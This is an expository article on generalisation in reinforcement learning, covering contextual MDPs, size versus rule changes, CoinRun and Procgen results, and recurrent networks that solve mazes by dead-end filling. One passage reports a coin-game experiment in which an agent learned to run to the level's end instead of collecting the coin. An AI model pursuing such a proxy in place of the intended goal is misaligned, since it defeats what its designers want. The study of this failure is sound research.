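# Generalisation in reinforcement learning: larger tasks and structurally new tasks

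## Larger tasks and new kinds of task

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state), chooses an action, and gets back a number (the reward) and the next state. The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that the agent collects more reward over an episode, which is one complete run of a task.

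Generalisation is how well a trained policy does on tasks it was not trained on. For a long time, most research did not test this. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that on the standard benchmarks of Atari games and simulated robots, researchers tested each policy in exactly the environment it had trained in, and that such policies often did badly after even slight changes to that environment.

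Size-based, or quantitative, generalisation is success on larger or longer tasks with the same rules. For example, an agent trained on small warehouse puzzles might solve bigger ones. Structural, or qualitative, generalisation is success on tasks that have different rules or need a different method of solution, such as warehouse puzzles in which the boxes behave differently.

### Writing down a collection of tasks

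The textbook model of a single task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a distribution over starting states. An MDP describes only one task, so it cannot distinguish training tasks from test tasks. The contextual Markov decision process (CMDP), which Hallak and colleagues proposed in 2015, adds a context, written $c$. The environment draws $c$ at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The context determines everything about the task except the available actions: the rewards, the transitions, the starting position and what the agent observes.

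A context can be a physical constant, a list of parameters, or the random seed a program uses to build a level. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) uses a small grid of four connected rooms, where the context is the agent's starting square and heading, the goal square and the positions of the doorways.

To test generalisation, an experimenter picks two sets of contexts, $C_{train}$ and $C_{test}$. The agent practises on the training set, and the experimenter then measures its average total reward, $R$, on the test set. The generalisation gap of a policy $\pi$ is

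$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{train}) - R(\pi, C_{test}).$$

A small gap between training and test performance does not by itself indicate skill, since a random policy does about equally badly on both sets of tasks. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend looking at test performance before the gap. A test is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training or practice on the test tasks. A policy with memory can still improve during the test, which is called adaptation.

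Researchers also speak of a task family, a set of problems that have the same rules and kind of goal and differ only in parameters such as layout, size or number of objects. An instance is one problem from the family. The definition of a CMDP doesn't require tasks to have the same rules. It accepts any collection of tasks with the same actions, and Kirk and colleagues say they assume no shared structure between contexts. Researchers therefore have to decide which differences between two contexts count as a change of rule.

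### One Sokoban level, four tests

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player on a grid pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there. Suppose a designer adds two mechanics to the game, and an agent trains on ten-by-ten levels with three boxes each. Some levels have ice, on which a pushed box slides until it hits something. Others have a gate that stays open only while a box rests on a pressure plate. No training level has both. The designer then changes one of the ice levels.

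Rearranging the walls, boxes and targets, while keeping the grid size and number of boxes the same, gives a new instance. Weltevrede and colleagues separate test tasks that the agent could have reached during training (same rooms and goal, different starting square) from those it could not (different doorways). In their experiments, more exploration during training improved results on both.

Enlarging the grid to twenty by twenty and using six boxes gives a larger instance. *ViDecide* (2026) reports a version of this test with video-generating models instead of reinforcement-learning agents. The models were trained on Sokoban with up to three boxes, then tested with four and five. On these levels and on larger boards of a second puzzle, one kind of model solved almost none and another solved 32% to 51%.

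A recombination task could add a gate and a plate to the ice level, so that the player has to slide a box across the ice and make it stop exactly on the plate. The agent has already learned to handle ice and plates, but it has never had to work out where a slide will end in order to open a gate.

A new primitive is a rule or skill that did not appear in training, so the agent could not have learned it there. For example, two boxes that touch might stick together and move as one from then on.

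Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, measured something close to this series using supervised learning on Sudoku-like grids. Their figures do not transfer directly to reinforcement learning, but the design is unusually clean. Each world combines a common base with two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. A small network that received a symbolic description of the active rules completed 99.2% of new puzzles in familiar worlds and 98.5% in worlds with a new combination of familiar rules. When they divided the pool into two groups, trained only on worlds that drew on one group at a time, and tested on worlds that mixed the groups, accuracy fell to 67.6%. Both tests count as "recombination", but the second is much harder. The level with ice and a plate is of this harder kind, because the two mechanics never appeared together in training.

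### Why size is hard when the rules stay the same

Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, independently of the other steps. It then finishes a task of $N$ steps with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. At an error rate of 1%, the agent finishes a 20-step task 82% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time, even though it is equally reliable at each step of both.

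*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates how many steps a task can have before the success rate drops to a chosen value $s$. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, the length is $N = \ln s / \ln(1-\varepsilon)$. For a 50% success rate, that is about 69 steps at 1% error and about 693 steps at 0.1%. A poor score on large levels is therefore weak evidence that an agent has failed to learn something specific to them. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) illustrates this with four software repairs that each succeed 80% of the time. All four succeed only 41% of the time, even when the length of the sequence makes no single repair harder.

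Real agents may not follow this arithmetic closely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, calls it "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a model that passed 94.9% of single subtasks passed 72.7% of chains of twenty, when the arithmetic predicts about 35%. Some of the difference probably comes from the grading, which did not recheck every earlier subtask. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord likewise gave up an earlier hypothesis that agents fail at a constant rate. One error can also make another more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites repeated runs of the same tasks in which a call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off course if the previous call had been.

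Sokoban is probably among the tasks where mistakes are hardest to recover from. A wasted step does little harm, but a box pushed into the wrong corner makes the level unsolvable. There is also no reason to expect the error rate to stay at 1% as levels grow, since every extra box adds ways for one push to spoil a later one. A careful experimenter would measure the error rate $\varepsilon$ on small levels, calculate the success rate on large levels if errors merely compounded at that rate, and treat only the shortfall below that prediction as a failure to generalise to size.

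In some tasks, a policy learned at one size can work at any size. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the children's game of hot and cold on an endless grid. The agent learns only whether its last move took it closer to the goal or farther away. Training episodes start within three steps of the goal, and test episodes start much farther out. An agent that stores a separate response for every history of moves and signals has no stored response once a test episode outlasts the training episodes. Mustakim and Lehnert prove a bound on this agent's lost reward that grows with the share of time it spends in histories it has not seen. But eight internal states, one for each direction of movement, are enough to play the game nearly as fast as possible. An agent that reduces its history to these eight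 states meets all of them within three steps of the goal, so the policy it learns in training works at any distance.

Their general result is that using fewer abstract states can improve performance on the longer task, provided the abstraction keeps the information the decision depends on. This condition is hard to meet in Sokoban, because whether a push is safe can depend on a box at the other end of the room, and a summary as small as eight directions can't include that box's position.

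### The agent must be able to tell the tasks apart

When tasks differ in their rules, there may be no single policy that is optimal on all of them, a problem that mostly does not arise when tasks differ only in size. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, argue that a benchmark should admit at least one policy that is optimal on every training and test task. Image recognition meets this condition automatically, because a picture of a dog still shows a dog when its brightness changes. Their example of a reinforcement learning benchmark that fails it is a simulated robot whose gravity changes between tasks while its observations contain only the positions and velocities of its joints. The best movement depends on gravity, which a policy cannot infer from a single observation. Even with unlimited training, the policy with the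 best average performance across the tasks will not be optimal on each of them.

Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the difficulty with a one-bit example. The context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If the context is hidden and both values are equally likely, every policy averages 0.5 on a single try, while a policy that sees the context can score 1. If the same context lasts for ten steps, a policy with memory can infer it from the first reward and get the other nine actions right, for an expected total of 9.5 out of 10.

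Irpan and Song also propose these two remedies, putting the changed parameter into the observation or giving the policy its own history so that it can infer the parameter. Irpan (2019) writes in *Recent RL Papers I've Worked On* that the problem is not well-founded if the dynamics change and the policy cannot observe the change. An agent that has to discover a rule also loses points while discovering it, like the half point lost on the first step, so it is unfair to compare its score with that of an agent that knew the rule from the start.

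In the Sokoban example, suppose the sticky boxes look just like ordinary ones. If an agent ruins its first such level, that is no evidence about its ability to generalise, because nothing on the screen distinguished this level from the ones it trained on. For the test to be sound, the agent has to be given the new rule, in words, symbols or worked examples, or be able to discover it. In a game with irreversible moves, discovering the rule requires a restart or a spare box to experiment on.

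Agents can know the rules of a task and still fail at it. When *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) gave agents a card with the rules of each puzzle game, the share of rules they could state correctly rose from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels they completed rose only from 50% to 60%. The form in which a rule is given also matters. Gangloff and Hůla tested networks on a held-out rule whose components had never appeared together in training. The network given a symbolic description solved 34.6% of the puzzles, compared with 52.1% for a network given no information about the rules and 65.0% for one shown two solved examples. They suspect that the first network had relied too heavily on the description, and hiding it in half of the training samples did raise the figure to 58.8%.

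Something similar happens in control tasks. In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot whose body mass varied, and it learned far worse when its observations included the mass. Unchanged optimality means that a good policy exists, but training still has to find it.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and the edge of a family

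The labels "quantitative" and "qualitative" have no formal definition. Researchers mostly use the terms interpolation and extrapolation, which they define by the range of the context parameters. Test contexts inside the training range call for interpolation, and those outside it call for extrapolation. For example, in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Packer, Gao and colleagues trained a simulated running robot with joint friction between 0.5 and 1.1 and tested it below and above that range. Across six such control tasks, PPO, a standard training algorithm, succeeded 78% of the time in the usual setting with no variation, 71% on interpolation and 48% on a combined measure of extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues add combinatorial interpolation, in which each parameter takes a value seen in training but the combination is new. Researchers still use these terms,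 for example in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), which has separate test sets for interpolation and extrapolation.

The two vocabularies do not line up.

| Test condition | Sokoban example | Survey term | Descriptive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh instance | New layout, same size | Interpolation | Quantitative, loosely |
| Larger instance | Bigger grid, six boxes | Extrapolation along an ordered scale | Quantitative |
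| Recombination | Ice and pressure plate together | Combinatorial interpolation | Qualitative |
| New primitive | Boxes that stick together | Extrapolation to an unseen category | Qualitative |

A paper that reports "extrapolation" may thus mean more boxes or a new law of motion. Packer and colleagues meant more or less friction under the same physics. Kirk and colleagues also guess that new combinations of familiar categories are easier than values beyond a familiar scale. If they are right, a qualitative test can be easier than a quantitative one. Tests on larger instances are common, and *AI Planning* (2024) reports that almost all work on generalised planning uses more objects in testing than in training. When a random seed generates the levels, the experimenter cannot choose which of these conditions to test, and Kirk and colleagues criticise such benchmarks partly for this reason.

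The line between the two kinds of generalisation also depends on how the tasks are described. If the Sokoban context is a layout plus three switches, for ice, gates and stickiness, then the sticky level belongs to the same family with one switch in a new position, and stickiness is a parameter rather than a new primitive. If the context is the game's source code, every puzzle that uses the four arrow keys belongs to a single family, and no rule is ever new. The definition of a CMDP permits both descriptions. Irpan and Song noticed a version of this problem when they wrote that what counts as variation within one MDP or between two "may be subjective". One of Gangloff and Hůla's held-out rules ties row 1 of the grid to row 6 with an offset of 3. The training set tied those rows with other offsets and used the offset 3 on other rows, so the held-out rule can correctly be described as either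 a new rule or a new setting of an old one.

Making a task larger can also change its structure. In a level with one box, the player never has to decide which box to move first. If there are two boxes in a narrow corridor, the player may have to push one out of the way, perhaps off its target, to let the other through. The rules are the same and the level is only slightly larger, but solving it takes a method that one-box levels never required.

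A claim of structural generalisation is therefore incomplete without a description of which primitives the designer recognises and exactly what the test set holds back (instances, sizes, combinations, rules or whole families). The designer is free to choose the description, but that choice doesn't change what the agent experienced. If the stickiness switch was off in every training episode, the agent had no information about what happens when it is on. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard policy to generalise correctly to such unfamiliar values, and they look instead to prior knowledge, built-in assumptions or adaptation during the test.

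## CoinRun and Procgen: new levels under the same rules

In 2018 OpenAI released CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing agents on levels they had not trained on. The player starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The coin is the only reward, and an episode ends when the player collects it, dies or reaches 1,000 steps. A program generates each level from a random seed, a method called procedural generation, so a researcher can train an agent on some seeds and test it on others. OpenAI's announcement post, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, compares the older practice of testing agents on their training levels to testing a supervised model on its training set.

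### How many levels it took

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained nine agents on CoinRun for 256 million steps each. Eight agents each had a fixed set of between 100 and 16,000 levels. The ninth had a practically endless supply and met about two million. They ran the experiment with a three-layer image network and with a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. They also ran a similar experiment on RandomMazes, a game in which the agent looks for the exit of a maze and sees only the nine-by-nine patch of squares around it. Both games give a fixed reward only for reaching the goal, so the scores amount to percentages of levels finished. Each cell below has the score on training levels, then the score on new ones.

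| Training levels | CoinRun, three-layer network | CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN | RandomMazes, IMPALA-CNN with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 | – |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 92.1 / 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 92.9 / 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 99.2 / 87.5 |
| 32,000 | – | – | 98.6 / 93.1 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 / 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 | 98.8 / 99.4 |

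An agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels finished nearly all of them but failed on a third of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the gap between scores on training levels and new levels almost disappeared for both a three-layer network and a deeper one. The deeper network improved on new levels while keeping its training score. The three-layer network gained 21 points on new levels but lost 10 on its training levels, so about a third of the narrowing came from doing worse in training.

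Cobbe and colleagues also improved test scores while keeping the training set fixed at 500 levels. They used standard techniques from supervised learning, such as penalising large network weights and masking random patches of the image. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more than any of these.

These results come from 2018 algorithms, so they don't establish a limit on what current algorithms can do. They remain useful because they show how much an agent could practise and still depend on having seen the level before.

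The mazes needed the most levels. OpenAI noted in its post a sizeable gap even with 20,000 levels, which fits the gaps of 12 points at 16,000 levels and 6 points at 32,000. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the cause was the agent's memory, which it needs to explore a maze it can see only in part. They wondered whether a different kind of memory network would generalise better.

The training and test mazes both have side lengths from 3 to 25, so the maze result does not show a failure to generalise to larger mazes. If every whole number in that range is equally likely, a training set of 16,000 mazes has about 700 of each side length, and a test maze of side 25 has a new layout but a familiar size. The published scores are also averages over all sizes, so it is unclear from them whether the large mazes caused most of the failures. A test of generalisation to larger mazes would train the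 agent on sides up to, for example, 15 and test it only on larger ones.

CoinRun's generator picks a difficulty from 1 to 3 for each level and uses it to set the number and length of the level's sections. Levels therefore differ in size, but no test level exceeds the maximum length possible in training.

### From one game to sixteen

Procgen, which OpenAI released in 2019, extends the method to 16 games, including a new version of CoinRun. In Miner, for example, the player digs for diamonds under falling boulders, and in Heist the player collects coloured keys to open locks in a maze. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues set out the standard test in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. An agent trains on 500 levels of a single game for 200 million steps and then plays levels from that game's full range. A version that needs less compute uses 200 easier levels and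 25 million steps.

In most of the games, agents needed far more than 500 levels, and in some as many as 10,000, before the gap closed. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 because generalisation was only beginning to appear at about that number. The gap in a standard Procgen result therefore depends partly on that choice, and it measures how much an agent learns from few levels.

In many of the games, training scores also rose as the training set grew, whereas in supervised learning they usually fall. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of easy and hard levels, which works as a curriculum because an agent can apply general skills learned on the easy levels to the hard ones.

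Cobbe and colleagues also showed how misleading the older kind of test could be. They trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as an Atari game presents them, where finishing one level leads to the next. The agents got good at the first several levels in most games, but a test on a randomly chosen sequence of levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

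Procgen varies quantities as well as layouts. The number of lanes to cross varies in Leaper, a version of Frogger; the boss's health varies in BossFight; and the mazes in Maze again range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25. The standard test uses the same ranges for training and testing. Procgen therefore tests only the first of the four conditions in the Sokoban example, the fresh instance. A researcher could get closer to a size test by training on the easy setting and testing on the hard one. Justesen and colleagues did something like this with other games in 2018. According to Cobbe and colleagues, they found that agents regularly overfitted to the difficulty they had trained on.

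### Why benchmark builders keep the rules fixed

Kirk and colleagues classified 55 environments that researchers could use to test generalisation. The starting situation, including the layout, varied in 76% of them, while the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to actions, varied in 35%. They attribute this mainly to engineering, since rearranging the objects in a simulator is easier than writing a simulator whose laws can change. Changing the reward raises the further problem of telling the agent its new goal.

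Once a generator with fixed rules works, it can also produce new levels with almost no extra work, and the designer can make them harder by raising a number. Builders of training tasks for language models have adopted the same design. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) collects over 100 generators for problems in algebra, logic, games and other areas, each with a program that checks the answers. In *Reasoning Core* (2026), each generator has a single number that controls, for example, the depth of a proof or the length of a plan. Difficulty can therefore rise smoothly as a model improves, but designers have no comparable way to adjust how new a rule is.

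When the rules are fixed, the designer can also write the generator to ensure that levels can be completed. The generator for Climber, one of the Procgen games, never puts an enemy where it would block the only way up, and Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of levels across the suite are solvable. A designer who also generated new rules would probably need a general solver to check each game, since a safeguard written for one set of rules may not work under another.

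Scores need similar care. To average over the 16 games, Cobbe and colleagues convert each raw score $R$ into

$$R_{norm} = \frac{R - R_{min}}{R_{max} - R_{min}}.$$

Here $R_{min}$ is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen, and $R_{max}$ is roughly the best possible score. Two games, StarPilot and FruitBot, had no obvious $R_{max}$, and finding one meant training an agent for eight billion steps. That much training is practical for a few games but not for thousands of different rule sets.

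All Procgen games also have the same 15 actions and use 64-by-64-pixel colour images as input, so one network fits every game. Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues (2022) keep more the same across tasks in *Avalon*, a 3D survival game. Its 20 tasks, such as climbing, throwing and hunting, all have the same actions, physics and reward. The agent always has to find food, and the generator creates different tasks by, for example, putting the food on top of a cliff. The researchers chose this design because earlier attempts to transfer skills between Atari games, which have little in common, had produced small or even negative gains.

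Irpan and Song point out that new wall textures in CoinRun do not change which action is best, so one policy can be optimal on every level. A benchmark that changes only appearance and layout easily meets this theoretical condition, which is harder to meet when the rules change.

Finally, testing on new levels allows precise measurement. In the CoinRun experiments, each score is an average over 10,000 episodes. Researchers who hold out whole games have far fewer test cases. *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning* (2023) split Procgen into 12 training games and 4 test games, and gave the model a few demonstrations of each new game. The model did better with more demonstrations. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) used the same split for a different method and reported negative results. With only four test games, one unusual game can change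 the average a lot.

### The objection to purely procedural benchmarks

Kirk and colleagues argue that benchmarks which rely entirely on procedural generation hold back research on generalisation. Researchers can't tell from a level's seed number how large the level is or what it contains. They can choose only how many seeds the agent trains on.

The test score is an average over everything that differs between levels. If an agent does badly, the cause could be unfamiliar colours, long corridors or a rare arrangement of enemies, and a researcher can't tell which from the score. Researchers also can't easily confirm that a test level has a combination of features missing from training, because they would have to label the generated levels or take the generator apart. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks are most useful for checking improvements to ordinary reinforcement learning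 algorithms, and of little use for studying a particular kind of generalisation.

They would keep procedural generation, which they say is often the only good way to get enough variety, but they recommend environments in which the researcher sets the important factors and the generator fills in the rest. In *Avalon*, for example, a researcher can set the width of a chasm or the number of predators, or put a ring of cliffs inside a ring of chasms so that the agent has to both jump and climb. With these controls, researchers can use the same game to test fresh instances, larger ones and new combinations separately.

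One defence of level-based tests is that an agent that fails on new levels is not ready for new rules. A game with new rules nearly always has new layouts too, so an agent that can't cope with new layouts will fail whatever the rules are. Kirk and colleagues' ranking of tests by difficulty is consistent with this, with values inside the training range at the easy end and unseen categories at the hard end. Albrecht and colleagues observe that existing agents typically fail even when the test levels come from the same distribution as the training levels.

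In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026), agents trained on 200 levels of Heist for 8 million steps did no better than random play on new levels. Agents trained for 25 million steps scored 6.9 on the training levels, where random play scored 3.5, but they still did no better than random play on new levels. Testing these agents on a version of Heist with different locks would therefore make little sense.

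This is a good argument for testing on new levels first, but a weaker one for stopping there, because a good score on new levels doesn't show how the agent will handle other changes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts an experiment with a coin game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway. The rules had not changed, and the failure did not require a larger level. The agent had learned to run to the end of the level, which in training earned the same reward as going for the coin. No number of new levels from the original generator could have revealed this, because that generator always put the coin at the end.

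The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether progress on new levels also brings progress on harder tests, and there is little direct evidence on this. Kirk and colleagues describe a method that plans with a learned model of the game and did much better on Procgen than earlier methods, with far less practice. Its results were less impressive on Meta-World, a set of robot tasks with differing goals. A single comparison between two very different domains is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that the two kinds of progress go together. Kirk and colleagues do accept part of the defence, since they think testing on held-out levels should be standard practice throughout reinforcement learning.

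### What researchers use Procgen for now

Procgen is still used regularly, mostly to compare networks and training methods. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) changed IMPALA-CNN so that it averages each feature over the whole image before choosing an action. Across all 16 games, their largest network scored 17% higher on new levels than IMPALA-CNN, with 35% fewer parameters. On the easy setting, the two kinds of network scored similarly on training levels but were further apart on new ones, so testing only on training levels would have largely missed the difference. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports that a training penalty favouring simpler functions improved generalisation on four games. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the 200-level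 test to evaluate a new variant of Q-learning.

In *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), agents practise inside a simulator learned from recordings of the game, then play held-out levels of the real game. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) tries to predict from an agent's network weights how well it will do on levels it has never seen. The CoinRun agents in that work trained on just 20 levels each.

Some recent work uses Procgen without testing generalisation. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains agents on 200 levels of each game and reports their scores on the same 200. That is reasonable for a study of how training works, but it means a Procgen score in a paper is not always a score on new levels.

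Scores on new levels can also depend on how the program chooses actions during the test. A trained policy gives each action a probability, and the program can either draw an action according to these probabilities or always take the most likely one. In Miner, Keshari's agents scored 5.9 on new levels with the first method and 0.6 with the second, while random play scored 1.2. In FruitBot, always taking the most likely action gave the better score. The effect would probably be smaller after the full 25 million training steps if longer training concentrated nearly all the probability on one action, since the two methods would then usually make the same choice. Keshari also checked the code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven tested on held-out levels, and all eleven drew actions at random from the policy's probabilities, nine of them without any explicit setting at the point where the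 test runs.

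## Mazes: larger grids, loops and open starting points

The agents in RandomMazes trained on mazes of every size, so their scores could not show whether a skill learned on small mazes works on large ones. Separate research has examined this by training neural networks on mazes of one small size and testing them on much larger ones.

These networks learned from solved mazes, not by reinforcement learning. Each training maze came with its correct path, and training adjusted the network until its output matched that path. The network receives a picture of the whole maze, with coloured squares for the start and goal, and marks every square of the route at once instead of moving one step at a time. Unlike RandomMazes agents, it therefore doesn't have to explore or remember where it has been.

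### Running one block for longer

An ordinary image network passes its input through a fixed series of layers, so it does the same amount of computation on every maze. A recurrent network applies one block of layers repeatedly, feeding the block's output back in as its next input. An experimenter can choose the number of repetitions, or iterations, and can therefore train with 20 and test with 2,000. The layers also apply the same small filters at every position in the picture, so the network accepts pictures of any size.

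Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained such networks on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 squares and tested them on 13×13 mazes. These sizes include the walls, so a 9×9 maze has five rows of five cells. An answer counted as correct only if every square was right. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and five more iterations at test time raised this to over 70%.

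Running the networks for much longer made them worse. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this overthinking and made two changes to prevent it. The first, which they called recall, feeds the original picture into the block at every iteration, so that the network always has access to the maze. For the second, they changed the training by running the block for a random number of iterations, then training the network to reach the solution from that point within a further random number. This discourages the network from learning a step that works only at, say, the fifth iteration.

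No network had trained on mazes larger than 9×9 or with more than 30 iterations. On 59×59 mazes, networks without recall solved none, those with recall solved 83% on average, and those with both changes solved 97%. Bansal and colleagues also tried 100 mazes of 201×201, of which 74 were solved. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel.

In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues ran a network on one maze for 50 iterations and then replaced its internal state with the state from a different maze. Networks with recall dropped the wrong solution and solved the maze in the input image almost every time.

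Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, offer an explanation of why some networks benefit from extra iterations. Write $x$ for the maze, $z_t$ for the network's internal state after $t$ iterations, and $f$ for the block, so that

$$z_{t+1} = f(x, z_t).$$

A network is path independent if it settles into the same behaviour whatever state it starts from. For example, repeatedly adding 1 to a number and halving the result leads towards 1 from any starting number, and extra steps only bring it closer. If one only adds 1 each time, the result depends on the starting number and on when one stops. Anil and colleagues found that, across several tasks, more path-independent networks did better on hard problems when given more iterations. Their own maze network solves directly for a state that the block leaves unchanged,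 $z^* = f(x, z^*)$.

### Three ways to change a maze

In all of this work, the test mazes differed from the training mazes only in size. No maze had loops, so exactly one route connected any two points, and every start was a dead end, with one open neighbour. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested the best network from each of the two 2022 projects on mazes that varied in size, loops and the number of open neighbours at the start. They call Bansal and colleagues' network DT-Net and Anil and colleagues' network PI-Net.

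Knutson and colleagues first changed only the size, testing 100 mazes at each of ten sizes from 9×9 to 99×99. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every maze. PI-Net was nearly perfect up to 59×59 and then declined. Its score also depended on a memory limit in the procedure that searches for the unchanging state. With the limit at 40, apparently the original value, PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze, and they raised the limit to 1,000 for their tests. A network can therefore score poorly on large mazes because of how the experimenter runs it rather than what it has learned.

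In the next test, the start could be anywhere in the maze, so it could have several open neighbours. On 9×9 mazes, the size used in training, DT-Net's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.72 and PI-Net's from 1.00 to 0.94. Some of these random starts were still dead ends, so DT-Net must have failed on more than 28% of the starts with more than one open neighbour. Accuracy dropped further with each additional neighbour, but the failure rate stayed fairly stable as the mazes grew.

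This result is odd because an open start doesn't make a maze larger or noticeably harder. One possible explanation is that the networks learned to mark any open square beside the start. This shortcut works when the start is a dead end, because its only open neighbour must be on the route. With an open start, it would mark wrong squares equally often in small and large mazes. Many of the errors were at the start or right beside it. But in other mazes the networks missed large parts of the path, which this shortcut does not explain, and Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in the failures.

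Finally, they added loops by removing each remaining wall between neighbouring cells with probability $p$. A maze with loops can have several routes, so any valid path of the shortest possible length counted as correct. Both networks' accuracy dropped steeply as soon as $p$ rose above zero. Running DT-Net beyond 30 iterations did not change its answers, so the extra computation that had let it solve 99×99 mazes did not help here.

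The picture given to the networks shows the whole maze, including every loop. A single method, such as searching outward from the start one step at a time, finds the shortest path in all of the mazes. The test therefore meets Irpan and Song's condition that one policy can be optimal on every task.

### What DT-Net had learned

A simple method called dead-end filling accounts for most of these results. It repeatedly fills in every cell that has only one open neighbour, unless the cell is the start or the goal. In the nine-cell maze below, lines mark the open passages, A is the start and I is the goal.

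```
A - B - C
    |   |
D - E   F
    |
G - H - I
```

In the first round, D, F and G each have one open neighbour, so the method fills them. This leaves C with only one open neighbour, B, so the method fills C in the second round. No dead ends remain, and the open cells A, B, E, H and I form the route.

The rule works at any size because the decision to fill a cell depends only on its immediate neighbours. A larger maze has longer dead-end branches, which take more rounds to fill but require no new kind of decision. The filters of a recurrent network suit this rule because they compare adjacent squares and apply the same operation everywhere in the picture. As in the game of hot and cold that Mustakim and Lehnert analyse, a small amount of information is enough at any scale, and small training tasks already contain all of it.

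Opening the wall between E and F turns cells B, C, F and E into a loop, in which each cell has at least two open neighbours. Dead-end filling then fills D and G and stops, leaving two ways from B to E, one direct and one through C and F. A loop far from the route also survives, so the method gives a wrong answer whenever there is a loop anywhere in the maze.

This lets us calculate how fast its accuracy should fall. A 5×5 grid has 40 pairs of neighbouring cells. A loop-free maze connects all 25 cells with 24 passages, which leaves 16 walls that would create a loop if removed. The chance that none of these walls is removed is $(1-p)^{16}$, which is 44% at $p = 0.05$, 19% at $p = 0.1$ and 3% at $p = 0.2$. The accuracy of a network that fills dead ends should therefore drop steeply as $p$ rises.

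Knutson and colleagues compared DT-Net with dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops. The two gave the same output 98.8% of the time, including the same wrong output on mazes with loops. This is stronger evidence that they work the same way than matching success rates would be, because two quite different methods can both be right but are unlikely to make identical mistakes. PI-Net's answers often looked similar to dead-end filling's but lacked some segments, so exact agreement was low.

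An earlier Alignment Forum post, *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, reached the same interpretation from a recurrent network's intermediate outputs. It also suggests two reasons why training would favour this method. Each maze has only one route, so the network never has to compare path lengths, and training rewards good answers after any number of iterations, which favours methods that need few of them.

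However, DT-Net does not fully match dead-end filling, which also works from an open start. If the start in the example is B instead of A, dead-end filling fills A along with the other dead ends and still finds the route. DT-Net often failed on such mazes, so it has learned something close to dead-end filling that works reliably only when the start is a dead end. Knutson and colleagues conclude that it learned the algorithm "partially".

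They also examined the networks' internal states after thousands of iterations. PI-Net always settled on a single state. DT-Net alternated between two states in 98 of 100 cases on 59×59 mazes, but it was more accurate than PI-Net on large mazes. Settling on one state is therefore not necessary for success on larger mazes. This doesn't contradict Anil and colleagues, whose definition of path independence allows a network to end in a repeating cycle.

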